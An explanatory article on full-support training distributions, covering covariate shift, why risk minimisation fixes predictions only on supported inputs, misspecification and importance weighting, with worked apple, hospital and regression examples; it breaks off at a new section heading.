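# Full-support input distributions in machine learning, and what happens when some inputs have zero training probability

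## What does it mean for a training distribution to have full support?

A training distribution has full support when every input that a model could receive has some chance of appearing in its training data. Many results in learning theory assume this because a model learns from examples, and an input with no chance of appearing supplies none, however much data one collects. The exact definition uses terms from supervised learning, in which a model learns from inputs paired with the correct outputs.

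### The basic terms

For example, an apple-sorting machine might use a camera to record each apple's colour (red or green) and size (small or large), then predict whether the apple is sweet or sour. The *input space* is the set of all inputs the machine could in principle receive, which here has four members. For simplicity, we assume that colour and size determine the taste, so each input has one correct output.

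The *training distribution*, written P, gives the probability of each input in training. Suppose the training apples come from an orchard where 50% are small and red, 30% are large and red, 20% are small and green, and none are large and green. The *test distribution*, written Q, gives the probability of each input when people evaluate or use the machine, for example on apples from a second orchard.

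A predictor is a rule that gives an output for every input. The *loss* measures how bad its output is on a single example; the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The *population risk* of a predictor h is its expected loss over the whole distribution:

R(h) = Σ P(x) · loss of h at x, with the sum running over all inputs x.

A predictor that errs only on small green apples has population risk 0.2. Nobody can compute this number without knowing P, and nobody knows P. Learners therefore minimise the *empirical risk*, which is the average loss on a finite sample. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the empirical risk as a surrogate. If three apples in a sample of ten are small and green, the same predictor has empirical risk 0.3.

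The *hypothesis class* is the set of predictors the learner can choose from. With four inputs and two possible answers, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible predictors. A learner that can use only the colour can choose from four of them.

Classical theory assumes that Q is the same as P. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this assumption to Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) and Valiant (1984). It often fails in deployment. The mildest failure is *covariate shift* ("covariate" is the statistician's word for an input), in which the distribution of inputs changes but the correct output for each input stays the same. Liu and colleagues give the example of two hospitals whose patients differ demographically, although symptoms and disease are related in the same way at both. Another example would be a second orchard that grows mostly green apples but has the same link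 between appearance and taste.

### Support when inputs are discrete

For discrete inputs, the *support* of P is the set of inputs with positive probability, and P has *full support* if that set is the whole input space. The orchard's distribution does not have full support because only three of the four inputs have positive probability. It would have full support if one apple in a thousand were large and green, since the probabilities need not be close to equal.

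The definition also works for infinite input spaces, such as the set of all finite strings of letters. We can list the strings and give the first one probability 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on. These probabilities are all positive and add up to 1, so the distribution has full support, even though most strings are extremely unlikely. A distribution over strings of even length can have infinitely many strings in its support, but it lacks full support because every string of odd length has probability zero. Yang and colleagues use this definition and explain that a learner sees random points from the support, with repetitions, and never sees the label of a point outside it.

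### Support when inputs are continuous

Suppose the camera now records each apple's weight as a real number, with weights spread evenly between 100 and 200 grams. The probability of a weight between 150 and 151 grams is 1/100, and between 150 and 150.01 grams it is 1/10,000. The probability of exactly 150 grams is smaller than that of every such interval, however short, so it is zero. The same argument applies to every other weight. If the support were the set of inputs with positive probability, it would be empty, so that definition doesn't work here.

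Mathematicians therefore define support using the region around a point. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) uses the definition that an input x belongs to the support if every open set containing x has positive probability. For weights, an "open set" can be read as a small interval around x. A weight of 150 grams is in the support because every interval around it has positive probability. A weight of 250 grams is not, because the interval from 240 to 260 grams has zero probability. The edge case of 200 grams is in the support because every interval around it includes part of the range where apples occur. A distribution has full support if every interval in the input space, however short, has positive probability.

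It is often easier to work with a density, the function p whose area over an interval is the probability of that interval. If p is positive everywhere, the distribution has full support. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, define the support as the set where the density is positive. The two definitions can disagree at isolated points. If the density of apple weights rises in a straight line from zero at 100 grams, then the density at 100 grams is zero, but every interval around that point has positive probability. Such a point makes no difference in practice, and Fang and colleagues treat two supports as different only when the difference has non-zero probability.

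A training distribution can have full support by the neighbourhood definition and still be unable to produce the inputs seen in testing. For example, it could give positive probability to every fraction between 100 and 200 and none to the irrational numbers. Every interval in that range contains fractions, so the distribution has full support. Yet a test weight drawn evenly from the same range is irrational with probability one, so training could never have produced it. Theorems about test error therefore often require *absolute continuity*, which means that any set of inputs with probability zero in training must also have probability zero in testing. A training density that is positive everywhere guarantees this for every test distribution that has a density. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) lists absolute continuity beside two assumptions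 that serve the same purpose elsewhere, positivity in causal inference and support overlap in importance sampling.

### Impossible, rare and merely missing

An input with zero probability is easily confused with one that has a tiny probability or one that just did not appear in the sample. The chance that an input with probability p is missing from n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is zero, this chance is 1 however large n is, but if p is positive, it approaches zero as n grows.

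- Small green apples have p = 0.2. A sample of ten apples contains none of them about 11% of the time, a sample of fifty about once in 70,000.
- An input with p = 0.000001 is missing from a million draws about 37% of the time. Ten million draws miss it about once in 22,000.
- Large green apples have p = 0. They are missing from every sample of every size.

A dataset alone does not show whether an input has zero probability or is just rare. If a million draws contain no large green apple, the probability might be zero or it might be one in ten million. Support is a property of the source that generates the data, so determining it usually requires knowing something about that source, such as that the orchard's only variety of green apple stays small. The term is not always used this way. *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (Nzoyem, 2026) uses "support" to mean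 the range that a finite set of points covers.

Whether a training distribution has full support also depends on how we define the distribution. Suppose an engineer trains a model by making many passes over a fixed collection of 10,000 photographs. If she defines P as the distribution of a random pick from that collection, every other photograph has probability zero. If she instead defines P as the distribution of photographs the camera produces, and treats the collection as a sample from it, other photographs may well have positive probability. Under either definition, more passes over the collection will never produce those other photographs, though taking more pictures with the camera might.

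### How the training and test supports can relate

Whether a gap in the training support does any harm depends on what the model meets later. Fang and colleagues distinguish four relations between the two supports. A model that diagnoses patients, with age as the input that varies, gives an example of each:

| Relation | Patients in training | Patients in use | In use, but impossible in training |
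|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | All ages, mostly young | All ages, mostly old | Nobody |
| Training wider | All ages | Children only | Nobody |
| Test wider | Adults only | All ages | Children |
| Partial overlap | Ages 18 to 65 | Ages 50 and over | Patients over 65 |

Two distributions can have the same support and still differ, as the first row shows. Fang and colleagues built the harder cases for their experiments from a standard collection of handwritten digits, with the task of telling odd from even. Training used only the digits 0 to 3. When the test used all ten digits, the test support was wider than the training support. When it used 2 to 9, the supports overlapped in part, since 0 and 1 occurred only in training. Fang and colleagues argue that these two cases are the more common ones today because of biases in how people collect data. For example, a training set may include only some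 of a category's subcategories. They also warn that existing statistical tests can detect that two distributions differ but are poor at detecting whether their supports differ.

Fang and colleagues define support over input-label pairs, so two distributions could have different supports even when their inputs have the same support. They consider this very rare, and their method checks only the inputs.

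Their four cases leave out training and test supports that don't overlap, as when a model is trained only on adults and then used only on children. Nzoyem reserves "out-of-support" for this situation. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) uses the term more broadly, for any test distribution that gives positive probability to a region where training gives none. The broader use is more helpful because a single uncovered region is enough to cause trouble.

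Full support rules out all such regions at once. If every input can occur in training, no test distribution over discrete inputs can contain one that could not, so the designer need not know in advance where the model will end up. (For continuous inputs the caveat about absolute continuity applies.)

Covariate shift is harder to define when the test distribution has wider support than the training distribution. Its definition says that the correct output for each input stays the same between training and test. Chen and Xia point out that the training distribution does not determine the correct output for inputs outside its support, because any conditional distribution of outputs given those inputs is compatible with it. For example, the claim that symptoms indicate the same diseases in children as in adults is an assumption about medicine that no number of adult records can establish.

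### Familiar parts in an unfamiliar combination

Green apples and large apples both occur in training, but large green apples do not. Netanyahu and colleagues call this case "out-of-combination" and define it for inputs with two components, x = (x₁, x₂). Each component of a test input lies in the support of that component's training distribution, but the pair may lie outside the support of the joint distribution.

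A training distribution can give zero probability to almost all possible inputs even when every value of every feature appears in training. Suppose each input consists of 20 bits. A distribution that produces only the all-zeros and all-ones inputs includes both values of every bit, but it never produces the other 1,048,574 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs. Checking each feature separately would not reveal this gap.

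Other inputs are outside the support because one component has a value that never occurs in training. Suppose a warehouse monitoring system reads ten bits, and the last bit is 1 when the main door is shut and 0 when it is open. If engineers collect all the training data with the door shut, the 512 of 1,024 possible inputs that end in 0 have probability zero. These include every reading the system would receive with the door open.

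The uncovered part of an input space can be far larger than the covered part. Yang and colleagues describe a model that learns to add five-digit numbers, fits its training data perfectly, and then fails on six-digit ones. Even if training covers all 10¹⁰ pairs of numbers with at most five digits, 99% of the 10¹² pairs with at most six digits lie outside the support. The rule of addition still applies to those pairs, and the problem of length generalization is whether a model learns that rule.

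Every input to a language model is a sequence of text fragments from a fixed list, called its vocabulary. If the source of the training text never produces one of these fragments, every input that contains it has zero training probability.

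## Why does the training loss fix the best predictor only on inputs that can occur?

The population risk weights the loss on each input by that input's probability, so an input with zero training probability contributes nothing to the risk. Two predictors that differ only on that input therefore have equal risk.

### The risk, one input at a time

Suppose that apples which look alike can now taste different, and that the sorting machine outputs a number between 0 and 1 as its estimate of the chance that an apple is sweet. The label y is 1 for a sweet apple and 0 for a sour one, and the loss for an output a is the squared error, (a − y)². The training probabilities are those of the first orchard:

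| Input | Training probability | True chance of sweet | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small red | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Large red | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Small green | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Large green | 0 | 0.7 | 0.21 |

The 0.7 describes large green apples that grow elsewhere.

Take any one row and call its true chance t. An output a costs (a − 1)² when the apple is sweet and a² when it is sour, so its expected loss is

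t(a − 1)² + (1 − t)a² = (a − t)² + t(1 − t).

The term t(1 − t) comes from the randomness of the taste, and no output can reduce it. It gives the last column of the table. The term (a − t)² is zero only when a = t. Multiplying each row by its probability and adding up gives the population risk:

R(h) = 0.143 + 0.5(a₁ − 0.9)² + 0.3(a₂ − 0.2)² + 0.2(a₃ − 0.5)² + 0 · (a₄ − 0.7)²

The squares involve four separate outputs, so the machine can minimise each one without affecting the others. The lowest risk is 0.143, which requires outputs of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 on the first three kinds of apple. The machine can output 0, 0.7 or 1 on large green apples without changing the risk. The empirical risk also has no term for large green apples, whatever the sample size.

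The textbook chapter *Foundations of Supervised Learning* gives the general form of this calculation. It takes the expected loss at each input, over the outputs that can occur with it, and then averages over the distribution of inputs to get the risk. The *Bayes predictor* gives the answer with the lowest expected loss at each input. The *excess risk* of another predictor is its risk minus the Bayes predictor's risk. In the apple example, the excess risk is the sum of the four weighted squares.

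If one apple in a thousand is instead large and green, and the share of small red apples falls to 0.499 to make room, the last term becomes 0.001(a₄ − 0.7)², and 0.7 is again the only optimal output. But errors on large green apples add little to the risk. Answering 0 for all of them adds only 0.00049, about as much as answering 0.87 instead of 0.9 for small red ones.

An input with positive probability has a unique best prediction only if a single prediction minimizes the expected loss there. Squared error guarantees this, but the loss that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one may not. Half of the small green apples are sweet, so "sweet" and "sour" are equally good guesses under that loss, however many of these apples the orchard grows. Reeve and Kabán (2021) make the same point more generally in *Statistical optimality conditions for compressive ensembles*, where their assumptions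 guarantee that a Bayes predictor exists but not that it is unique.

### Cross-entropy

Classifiers and language models usually minimise cross-entropy instead of squared error. The model gives a probability q(y|x) to every possible output y. The loss on an example is −log q(y|x), where y is the observed output, so the loss is large when the model gave that output a low probability.

Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, rewrite the population version of this loss in two steps. They first split the expectation into an average over inputs and, for each input, an average over outputs. They then add log p(y|x), the logarithm of the true probability, inside the inner average. This term does not depend on the model, so adding it leaves the minimiser unchanged. For discrete inputs the result is

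Σ P(x) · KL(p(·|x) ‖ q(·|x)), with the sum running over all inputs x.

KL stands for the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far the model's distribution q is from the true distribution p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · log(p(y)/q(y)), with the sum running over all outputs y.

The excess risk under cross-entropy is the KL divergence between the true and predicted distributions at each input, averaged over the training distribution. This divergence is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

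For example, if the machine gives small red apples a 0.8 chance of being sweet when the true chance is 0.9, the divergence is about 0.037 (with natural logarithms). Half the apples are small and red, so this adds about 0.018 to the risk. If it gives large green apples a 0.01 chance of being sweet, the divergence there is about 2.6, but this adds nothing to the risk because large green apples have zero probability.

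Cross-entropy penalizes extreme errors on rare inputs more heavily than squared error does. If one apple in a thousand is large and green, an output of 0.01 for those apples adds 0.0026 to the risk. An output of exactly 0 makes the risk infinite, because it assigns zero probability to an outcome that occurs. If large green apples have probability zero, even an output of 0 adds nothing to the risk, because the expectation counts zero times infinity as zero.

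Müller and colleagues conclude that the minimiser recovers the true conditional distribution on inputs in the support of P. Recovering it requires unlimited data, a network that can represent the distribution, and training that finds the optimum. Even then, the result does not cover inputs outside the support.

### The undefined conditional

One might still hope that the training distribution contains the right answer for a missing input and that the loss merely fails to extract it. The definition of conditional probability rules this out:

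p(y|x) = p(x, y)/p(x)

In the orchard, 45% of all apples are small, red and sweet, and 50% are small and red, so the chance that a small red apple is sweet is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. For large green apples, the same formula gives 0/0. Müller and colleagues note that p(y|x) is "simply not defined" where p(x) = 0. This is why, as Chen and Xia observe, any conditional distribution for such inputs is compatible with the training distribution.

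The figure of 0.7 was therefore an extra fact about apples that the training distribution does not contain. In a second world, large green apples could be sweet with chance 0.1 while everything else stayed the same. The orchard would produce the same data in both worlds, so a learner that has only the data must output the same numbers in both. Its output for large green apples will be wrong by at least 0.3 in one of them. This holds for any learning method, including ones that do not minimise a loss.

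### Continuous inputs

Suppose the machine sees only an apple's weight, spread evenly between 100 and 200 grams. Let f(x) be the true chance that an apple of weight x is sweet. The sum over inputs becomes an integral, and the excess risk under squared error is

∫ (h(x) − f(x))² dP(x).

Each individual weight has probability zero, so an engineer could change the machine's output at exactly 150 grams, or at any finite list of weights, without changing the risk. Changing the output by a noticeable amount on the whole interval from 150 to 151 grams, which has probability 1/100, would change the risk. The excess risk is zero exactly when h equals f outside a set of probability zero, so the minimiser is unique *almost everywhere*.

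For continuous predictors, full support turns this into uniqueness at every point. The proof is short:

1. Suppose g and h are continuous, both have zero excess risk, and they differ at some point x₀, say by 0.2.
2. Because they are continuous, they still differ by at least 0.1 throughout some small interval around x₀.
3. Full support gives that interval positive probability.
4. But g and h each equal f almost everywhere, so the set on which they differ from each other has probability zero.

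Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so g and h agree everywhere.

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) uses continuity in this way for classifiers trained with cross-entropy. A network that can represent the true class probabilities must match them for almost every input to minimize the loss, and continuity extends the match to the whole support.

Continuity also helps with the distribution from the previous section that produces only fractions between 100 and 200. Every irrational weight in that range has fractions arbitrarily close to it, so a continuous predictor that is correct on all the fractions can take only one value there. If f is also continuous, that value is correct.

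The argument works only if f is continuous, or at least equals a continuous function almost everywhere. Suppose apples below 150 grams are always sour and heavier ones always sweet. A continuous predictor that rises from 0 to 1 over a one-gram range centred on 150 has an excess risk of about 0.0008. Narrowing the range to a tenth of a gram divides the excess risk by ten, but no continuous predictor brings it to zero, so the class of continuous functions has no minimiser.

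Continuity doesn't determine the predictor's outputs beyond the edge of the support either. It determines the output at 200 grams, but the curve can go up or down beyond that point without changing the risk.

Networks can compute the same unique predictor in many ways internally. Zhou and Klindt study a network that first encodes its input as a list of numbers and then computes class scores from the list. If the list is longer than the task requires, part of it can vary in any way that leaves the scores unchanged. The loss depends only on the network's outputs, so it does not constrain that part, even under full support.

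### When the input is a whole data set

The support condition is more demanding when each input is itself a data set. A *neural process* is a network that takes a small data set, called the context set, and predicts further values. For example, it might use temperature readings from several weather stations to predict the temperature elsewhere. The ideal solution is the *posterior prediction map*, which assigns to each context set the correct distribution over the remaining values. *Translation Equivariant Transformer Neural Processes* (2024) states the standard guarantee that the training objective reaches its global maximum if and only if the model recovers this map.

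Bruinsma (2022), in *Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes*, identifies the context sets that the guarantee covers. The objective is an average KL divergence over random context sets and random *target inputs*, the places where the model must predict. He chooses a collection of context sets and assumes that training gives positive probability to every open set within it. Among continuous prediction maps, every minimiser then equals the posterior prediction map on that collection. To prove this, he first shows that the posterior prediction map is continuous, then applies the continuity argument above. He lets the collection leave out some possible data sets because training is unlikely to span them all, and the result does not apply to those left out.

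Suppose training uses context sets of one to fifty readings. Continuity does not determine the predictions for fifty-one readings. Bruinsma defines the distance between data sets of different sizes as infinite, so no sequence of smaller sets gets close to a set of fifty-one.

Training must also cover the target inputs. Bruinsma considers models whose predictions are Gaussian. A mean for each value and a covariance for each pair of values fully describe such a prediction. To recover the covariances, training must include target sets with at least two inputs. If every target set has only one, no term of the loss involves the relation between two values. Recovering a whole distribution that may not be Gaussian requires arbitrarily large target sets.

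Some ambiguity can remain even when training covers every context set. A simpler kind of neural process predicts each value separately and splits its uncertainty into two parts, one for the unknown curve and one for measurement noise. Bruinsma shows that the loss determines only the sum of the two variances. If the true variances are 3 for the curve and 1 for the noise, a model with 3.5 and 0.5 is also optimal.

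### Uniqueness without full support

In the four-apple example, full support was necessary because each of the machine's outputs could vary independently. Many hypothesis classes don't allow this. Suppose the machine uses only colour, so it must give the same output for small and large green apples. Minimising the risk then sets that output to 0.5, even for large green apples, which never occur in training.

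Linear regression is the standard example of a class that links its outputs. The predictor multiplies each feature of the input x by a weight and adds up the results, which we can write as xᵀb for a vector of weights b. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) defines the population version of least squares, in which b minimises E[(y − xᵀb)²] over the whole distribution. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

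E[xxᵀ] b = E[xy].

The entries of the matrix E[xxᵀ] are the average products of pairs of features. The equation has exactly one solution if this matrix is invertible. Let d be the difference between two weight vectors. Their predictions differ by xᵀd, and the average squared difference is dᵀE[xxᵀ]d. If the matrix is invertible, this average is positive for every nonzero d, so any two different weight vectors give different predictions on a set of training inputs with positive probability. If the matrix is not invertible, some nonzero d satisfies xᵀd = 0 with probability one. With two features, this means that the training inputs lie on one line through the origin with probability one.

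Two inputs can therefore be enough to determine both weights of a linear model. Suppose the truth is y = 2x₁ + x₂, and training produces only (1, 0) and (0, 1), each half the time. The second-moment matrix is diagonal with both diagonal entries equal to 1/2, so it is invertible. The outputs 2 and 1 give the weights, and the model correctly predicts 11 at (3, 5). Full support is sufficient for uniqueness here but not necessary, since the minimiser is unique and correct on the whole plane even though the support is only two points.

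An infinite amount of varied data can also fail to determine the weights. Suppose x₁ = x₂ throughout training, perhaps because two sensors always record the same quantity. When both features equal s, the model predicts (w₁ + w₂)s and the truth is 3s. Every pair of weights that adds up to 3 has zero loss:

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Prediction at (1, 1) | Prediction at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the truth | 3 | 2 |
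| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 3) | 3 | 0 |
| (100, −97) | 3 | 100 |

The optimal pairs form a line, and all of them give the same predictions on inputs that can occur in training. Which pair the model learns depends on the training procedure. If one sensor fails after deployment and reads zero, the model's error could be any size. As with the apples, giving such an input a small probability in training makes the optimal pair unique. If one training input in a thousand is (1, 0) and the rest are (1, 1), the matrix is invertible and (2, 1) is the only minimiser, although the weights (3, 0) add just 0.001 to the risk.

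### Unique, but dependent on the training distribution

The colour-only machine had a unique answer for large green apples, but it was 0.5 when the truth was 0.7. Its hypothesis class is *misspecified*, meaning that it does not contain the true rule. The machine has to give all red apples the same output, although small ones are sweet with chance 0.9 and large ones with chance 0.2. The best output is about 0.64, the average of these two chances weighted by how common each size is among red apples. In an orchard where the two sizes swap shares, the best output is about 0.46, even though each kind of apple is as likely to be sweet as before.

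Full support does not remove this dependence. Take an input that is either 0 or 1, with a target equal to the input, and a predictor that must always output the same constant c. If P gives x = 1 probability p, the risk under squared error is

(1 − p)c² + p(1 − c)²,

and its minimum is at c = p. As long as p is strictly between 0 and 1, the distribution has full support and the minimiser is unique. But the minimiser is 0.1 if p is 0.1, and 0.9 if p is 0.9. A predictor free to choose its two outputs separately would answer 0 and 1 in both cases.

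The same thing happens when analysts fit a straight line to a curve. Let y = x², and let x follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1, which has full support on the real line. The slope of the best line is 2m, so it is 0 for inputs centred on 0 and 10 for inputs centred on 5. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) explains that traditional regression theory treats the distribution of inputs as irrelevant to the parameters, which is not justified when the model is misspecified.

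This can make sound studies appear to contradict each other. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) describes two studies that use the same variables and the same model but get different parameter values because their inputs are concentrated in different regions. Such differences often show up in meta-analyses, which compare many studies. The paper also points out that misspecification is harder to notice when the inputs cover a narrow range. If the inputs are spread evenly over an interval of width 2, the best straight line misses the curve y = x² by up to 0.67. Over an interval of width 0.1, it misses by less than 0.002, so the line looks like the true rule.

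*Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines a regression as misspecified if the quantity it estimates depends on the distribution of the inputs. By this definition, the line fitted to y = x² is misspecified, but a line fitted to data from a linear rule is not.

However, a class can lack the true rule and still have a minimiser that does not depend on the input probabilities. Suppose the apple machine can choose its output for each input separately but cannot go above 0.8. The best output for small red apples is then 0.8, whether they make up half the crop or a tenth. The input probabilities can affect the minimiser when a class forces different inputs to share an answer, because improving the answer for one input can make it worse for another. Bruinsma's Gaussian models are like the capped machine. Although the true distribution may not be Gaussian, the optimal model still matches its mean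 and covariance on every context set in the covered collection, however common each set is.

Large neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, which makes misspecification less severe, but a particular architecture can still be unable to represent some functions. Müller and colleagues give the example of an encoder-only transformer that receives no information about the position of its inputs. It cannot count how often an identical input is repeated, because its attention mechanism takes weighted averages. If the right answer depends on that count, minimising the loss does not lead to the true distribution, even on inputs that training covers.

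When a model is misspecified, the way an analyst weights the data also affects what she estimates. *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (2025) compares ordinary least squares, which weights all observations equally, with weighted least squares. As the data grow, both approach the same parameter if the model is correct, but different ones if it is not. In the constant-predictor example with p = 0.1, counting each observation at x = 1 nine times moves the optimum from 0.1 to 0.5. Importance weighting uses this effect to fit a model to the test distribution. But no finite weight helps with an input whose training probability is zero, because its product with zero is still zero.

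## When does low training error carry over to a different test distribution?

A predictor can do worse in testing than in training for two reasons. The inputs it gets wrong may be more common in testing, and some test inputs may have had zero probability in training. A short calculation bounds how much error each can add.

### A bound on the test risk

Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and 1 and the correct output for each input stays the same. Write L(x) for the expected loss of a predictor h at input x. The test risk is the average of L over the test distribution:

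R_Q(h) = Σ Q(x) · L(x), with the sum running over all inputs x.

For an input in the training support, the *density ratio* w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) is the number of times more likely that input is in testing than in training. Let W be the largest value of this ratio on the support. Then Q(x) is at most W · P(x), so the covered inputs contribute at most W times the training risk R_P(h). Outside the support, the training risk contains no information about L(x). All we know is that L(x) is at most 1, so these inputs contribute at most their total test probability. Adding the two parts gives

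R_Q(h) ≤ W · R_P(h) + Q(outside the support of P).

The same argument works for densities, with integrals in place of sums. If the training risk is 0.01, W is 5, and 10% of test inputs lie outside the support, the test risk is at most 5 × 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.15.

A model can reach this limit. Suppose a diagnostic model trains on patients aged 18 to 65. Patients aged 64 make up 1% of the training distribution and 5% of the test distribution, and patients over 65 make up another 10% of the test distribution. If the model misdiagnoses everyone in these two groups and nobody else, its training risk is 0.01 and its test risk is 0.15.

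With more training data, the model could learn about 64-year-olds. The bound falls to 0.105 if the training risk is 0.001, and to 0.10 if it is zero. It can't go lower, because the training source has no records of patients over 65. The model might still diagnose all of these patients correctly, since the bound is only a worst case. But if each diagnosis is a yes or a no, the correct answers for these patients could all be the opposite of the model's.

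The bound becomes useless when a single rare group makes W very large. Suppose a group of patients has probability 0.0001 in training and 0.02 in use. Then W is 200 and the bound is 2.1, although the loss can't exceed 1. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, prove a version that avoids this. The analyst picks a threshold, and inputs with a training density below it get a weight of 1 instead of their true ratio. The bound then adds the amount by which those inputs' test probability exceeds their training probability. For the rare group this adds only 0.0199 and lowers the bound to about 0.17.

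### Importance weighting

Importance weighting uses the density ratio to estimate the test risk from training examples. It multiplies the loss on each example by the ratio for that input and takes the average:

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · loss of h on (xᵢ, yᵢ), with the sum running over the n training examples.

The expected value of each term is Σ P(x) · w(x) · L(x), which equals Σ Q(x) · L(x) summed over the inputs in the training support. If the support covers every test input, this sum equals the test risk, and the estimator is unbiased for any fixed predictor (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning*).

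If the training support does not cover every test input, the weighted sum leaves out the loss on the missing inputs. Fang and colleagues prove that the weighted risk is then lower than the test risk for every predictor, as long as the loss is always positive and the missing inputs have positive test probability. In the hospital example, the weighted estimate approaches 0.05 as the number of patients grows, which is a third of the true test risk of 0.15.

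In practice, the engineer also has to estimate the ratios, usually from unlabelled test inputs. Fang and colleagues know of no unbiased way to do this, so with estimated weights the best one can hope for is an estimate that converges to the right value. Missing inputs can distort the weights too. Lu and colleagues describe a method called least-squares importance fitting, which looks for a function g close to w by minimising

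½ E_P[g(x)²] − E_Q[g(x)].

This expression comes from expanding the squared error ½ E_P[(g − w)²], replacing E_P[g · w] with E_Q[g], and dropping a constant. The replacement is valid only if the training distribution covers the test inputs. At a test input outside the training support, increasing g always lowers the objective, so only regularisation or a restricted choice of g keeps the estimate finite.

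Another method, kernel mean matching, requires the weights to average 1 over the training distribution. The true weights in the hospital example average 0.9, because 10% of the test probability lies outside the training distribution's support. Forcing the average to 1 hides this shortfall, which would otherwise be a sign that training misses some test inputs.

### When the weights matter

Weighting matters most for a misspecified class, where a predictor must trade errors on some inputs against errors on others. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, give an extreme example. With one choice of numbers, it goes as follows:

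- Training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct label is 0 between 0.97 and 0.99, and 1 everywhere else.
- The learner can only use a threshold: it answers 1 below some point and 0 from that point on.
- Test inputs are spread evenly between 0.99 and 1, so their correct label is always 1.

The best threshold for the training distribution is 0.97. It is wrong only on inputs above 0.99, so its training risk is 0.01. The test distribution contains only those inputs, so the test risk is 1. The density ratio there is 100, so the change-of-measure bound is 100 × 0.01 = 1 and holds with equality. Importance weighting gives inputs above 0.99 a weight of 100 and all others a weight of 0, so the learner moves its threshold to 1 and makes no test errors.

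Reweighting also helps the colour-only apple machine when small and large red apples swap shares in the new orchard. Weighting small red apples by 0.6 and large ones by 1.67 moves its output for red apples from 0.64 to 0.46, the best output for the new orchard, without using any labels from that orchard.

A machine that uses both colour and size doesn't need the example weights, since its best outputs are the same in both orchards. Likewise, a network with zero loss on every training example stays optimal if those weights change to other positive numbers.

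Weights also make the estimate noisier. With a sample of 100 patients, each misdiagnosed 64-year-old adds 0.05 to the weighted estimate. The sample contains none about 37% of the time, one about 37% of the time, and two or more otherwise, so the estimate is often 0 or at least 0.10. Lu and colleagues describe a compromise that raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one half turns a weight of 100 into 10. This makes the fit more stable, but the weighted error is no longer an unbiased estimate of the test risk.

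### Adding data from outside the support

Fang and colleagues extend importance weighting to test inputs that training does not cover. They split the test risk into two parts. If α is the test probability of the training support, then

test risk = α · (average test loss inside the support) + (1 − α) · (average test loss outside it).

Importance weighting can estimate the first average from training examples, with ratios computed from only the test inputs inside the support. Estimating the second average takes labelled examples from outside the support, so the method requires a small labelled validation set drawn from the test distribution.

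To decide which validation examples lie outside the support, Fang and colleagues briefly train a network on the training data and use it to extract features from each input. They then fit a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around a single set of points, to the training features. They use the validation examples inside the boundary to help estimate the weights, and add those outside it directly to the training set. The share of validation examples inside the boundary gives an estimate of α.

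Two small experiments show why the extra labels matter. The inputs lie in four squares arranged two by two. The 200 training points come only from the two squares on the left, while the validation set has one point from each square. When labels on the right match those on the left, ordinary importance weighting works well, because the straight boundary learned on the left is also correct on the right. It classifies only half the test inputs correctly when the labels on the right are reversed, since the training data are the same as before. The extended method does well in both cases because it also uses the labelled validation points from the right-hand squares.

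Fang and colleagues also tested their method on images of handwritten digits. All the training digits were red, while the test digits were red, green or blue in equal shares. With two validation images per digit, the method generally beat ordinary importance weighting. They inspected the networks' first filters and found that only their method had produced useful weights for all three colour channels.

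However, the method still relies on the support condition, which it meets by using new data. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that it needs enough validation data from exactly the test distribution. It also uses the same few examples from outside the training support for both training and validation, which may overstate how well the model does outside that support.

### One sample size for every rule

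Full support in the training distribution gives a stronger guarantee when the learner knows that the true rule is one of finitely many. Yang and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no labels and inputs that can be listed one by one, such as the positive whole numbers. For any tolerated test error and any tolerated chance of failure, both above zero, there is a learner and a finite sample size that together meet both limits, whichever rule is true.

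For example, suppose a learner must find out which whole numbers get a "yes", and knows that the rule is one of these three:

| Number | "Yes if even" | "Yes if a multiple of 4" | "Never yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, … | No | No | No |
| 2, 6, 10, … | Yes | No | No |
| 4, 8, 12, … | Yes | Yes | No |

The proof has four steps:

1. The learner puts the rules in a fixed order and outputs the first one that fits every training example.
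2. Any two different rules disagree on at least one input. Full support gives every such set of disagreements positive training probability. Because there are finitely many pairs of rules, there is a smallest of these probabilities, which we can call a.
3. A sample of n examples misses a given disagreement set with probability at most (1 − a)ⁿ. With M rules, the chance of missing any of the sets is at most M(M − 1)(1 − a)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows.
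4. If the sample contains an input from every disagreement set, only the true rule fits all the examples, so the learner outputs it.

Suppose training gives the number 1 probability 1/2, the number 2 probability 1/4, and so on. The smallest probability that two rules disagree is then 1/15, for the last two rules, which disagree on multiples of 4. A sample of 70 examples is enough to find the true rule with at least 95% probability.

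Since the learner recovers the rule exactly, the same 70 examples work for every test distribution, including one that produces only numbers above a million. But the required sample size depends on the training distribution, and it grows as the smallest disagreement probability shrinks.

### When infinitely many inputs are not enough

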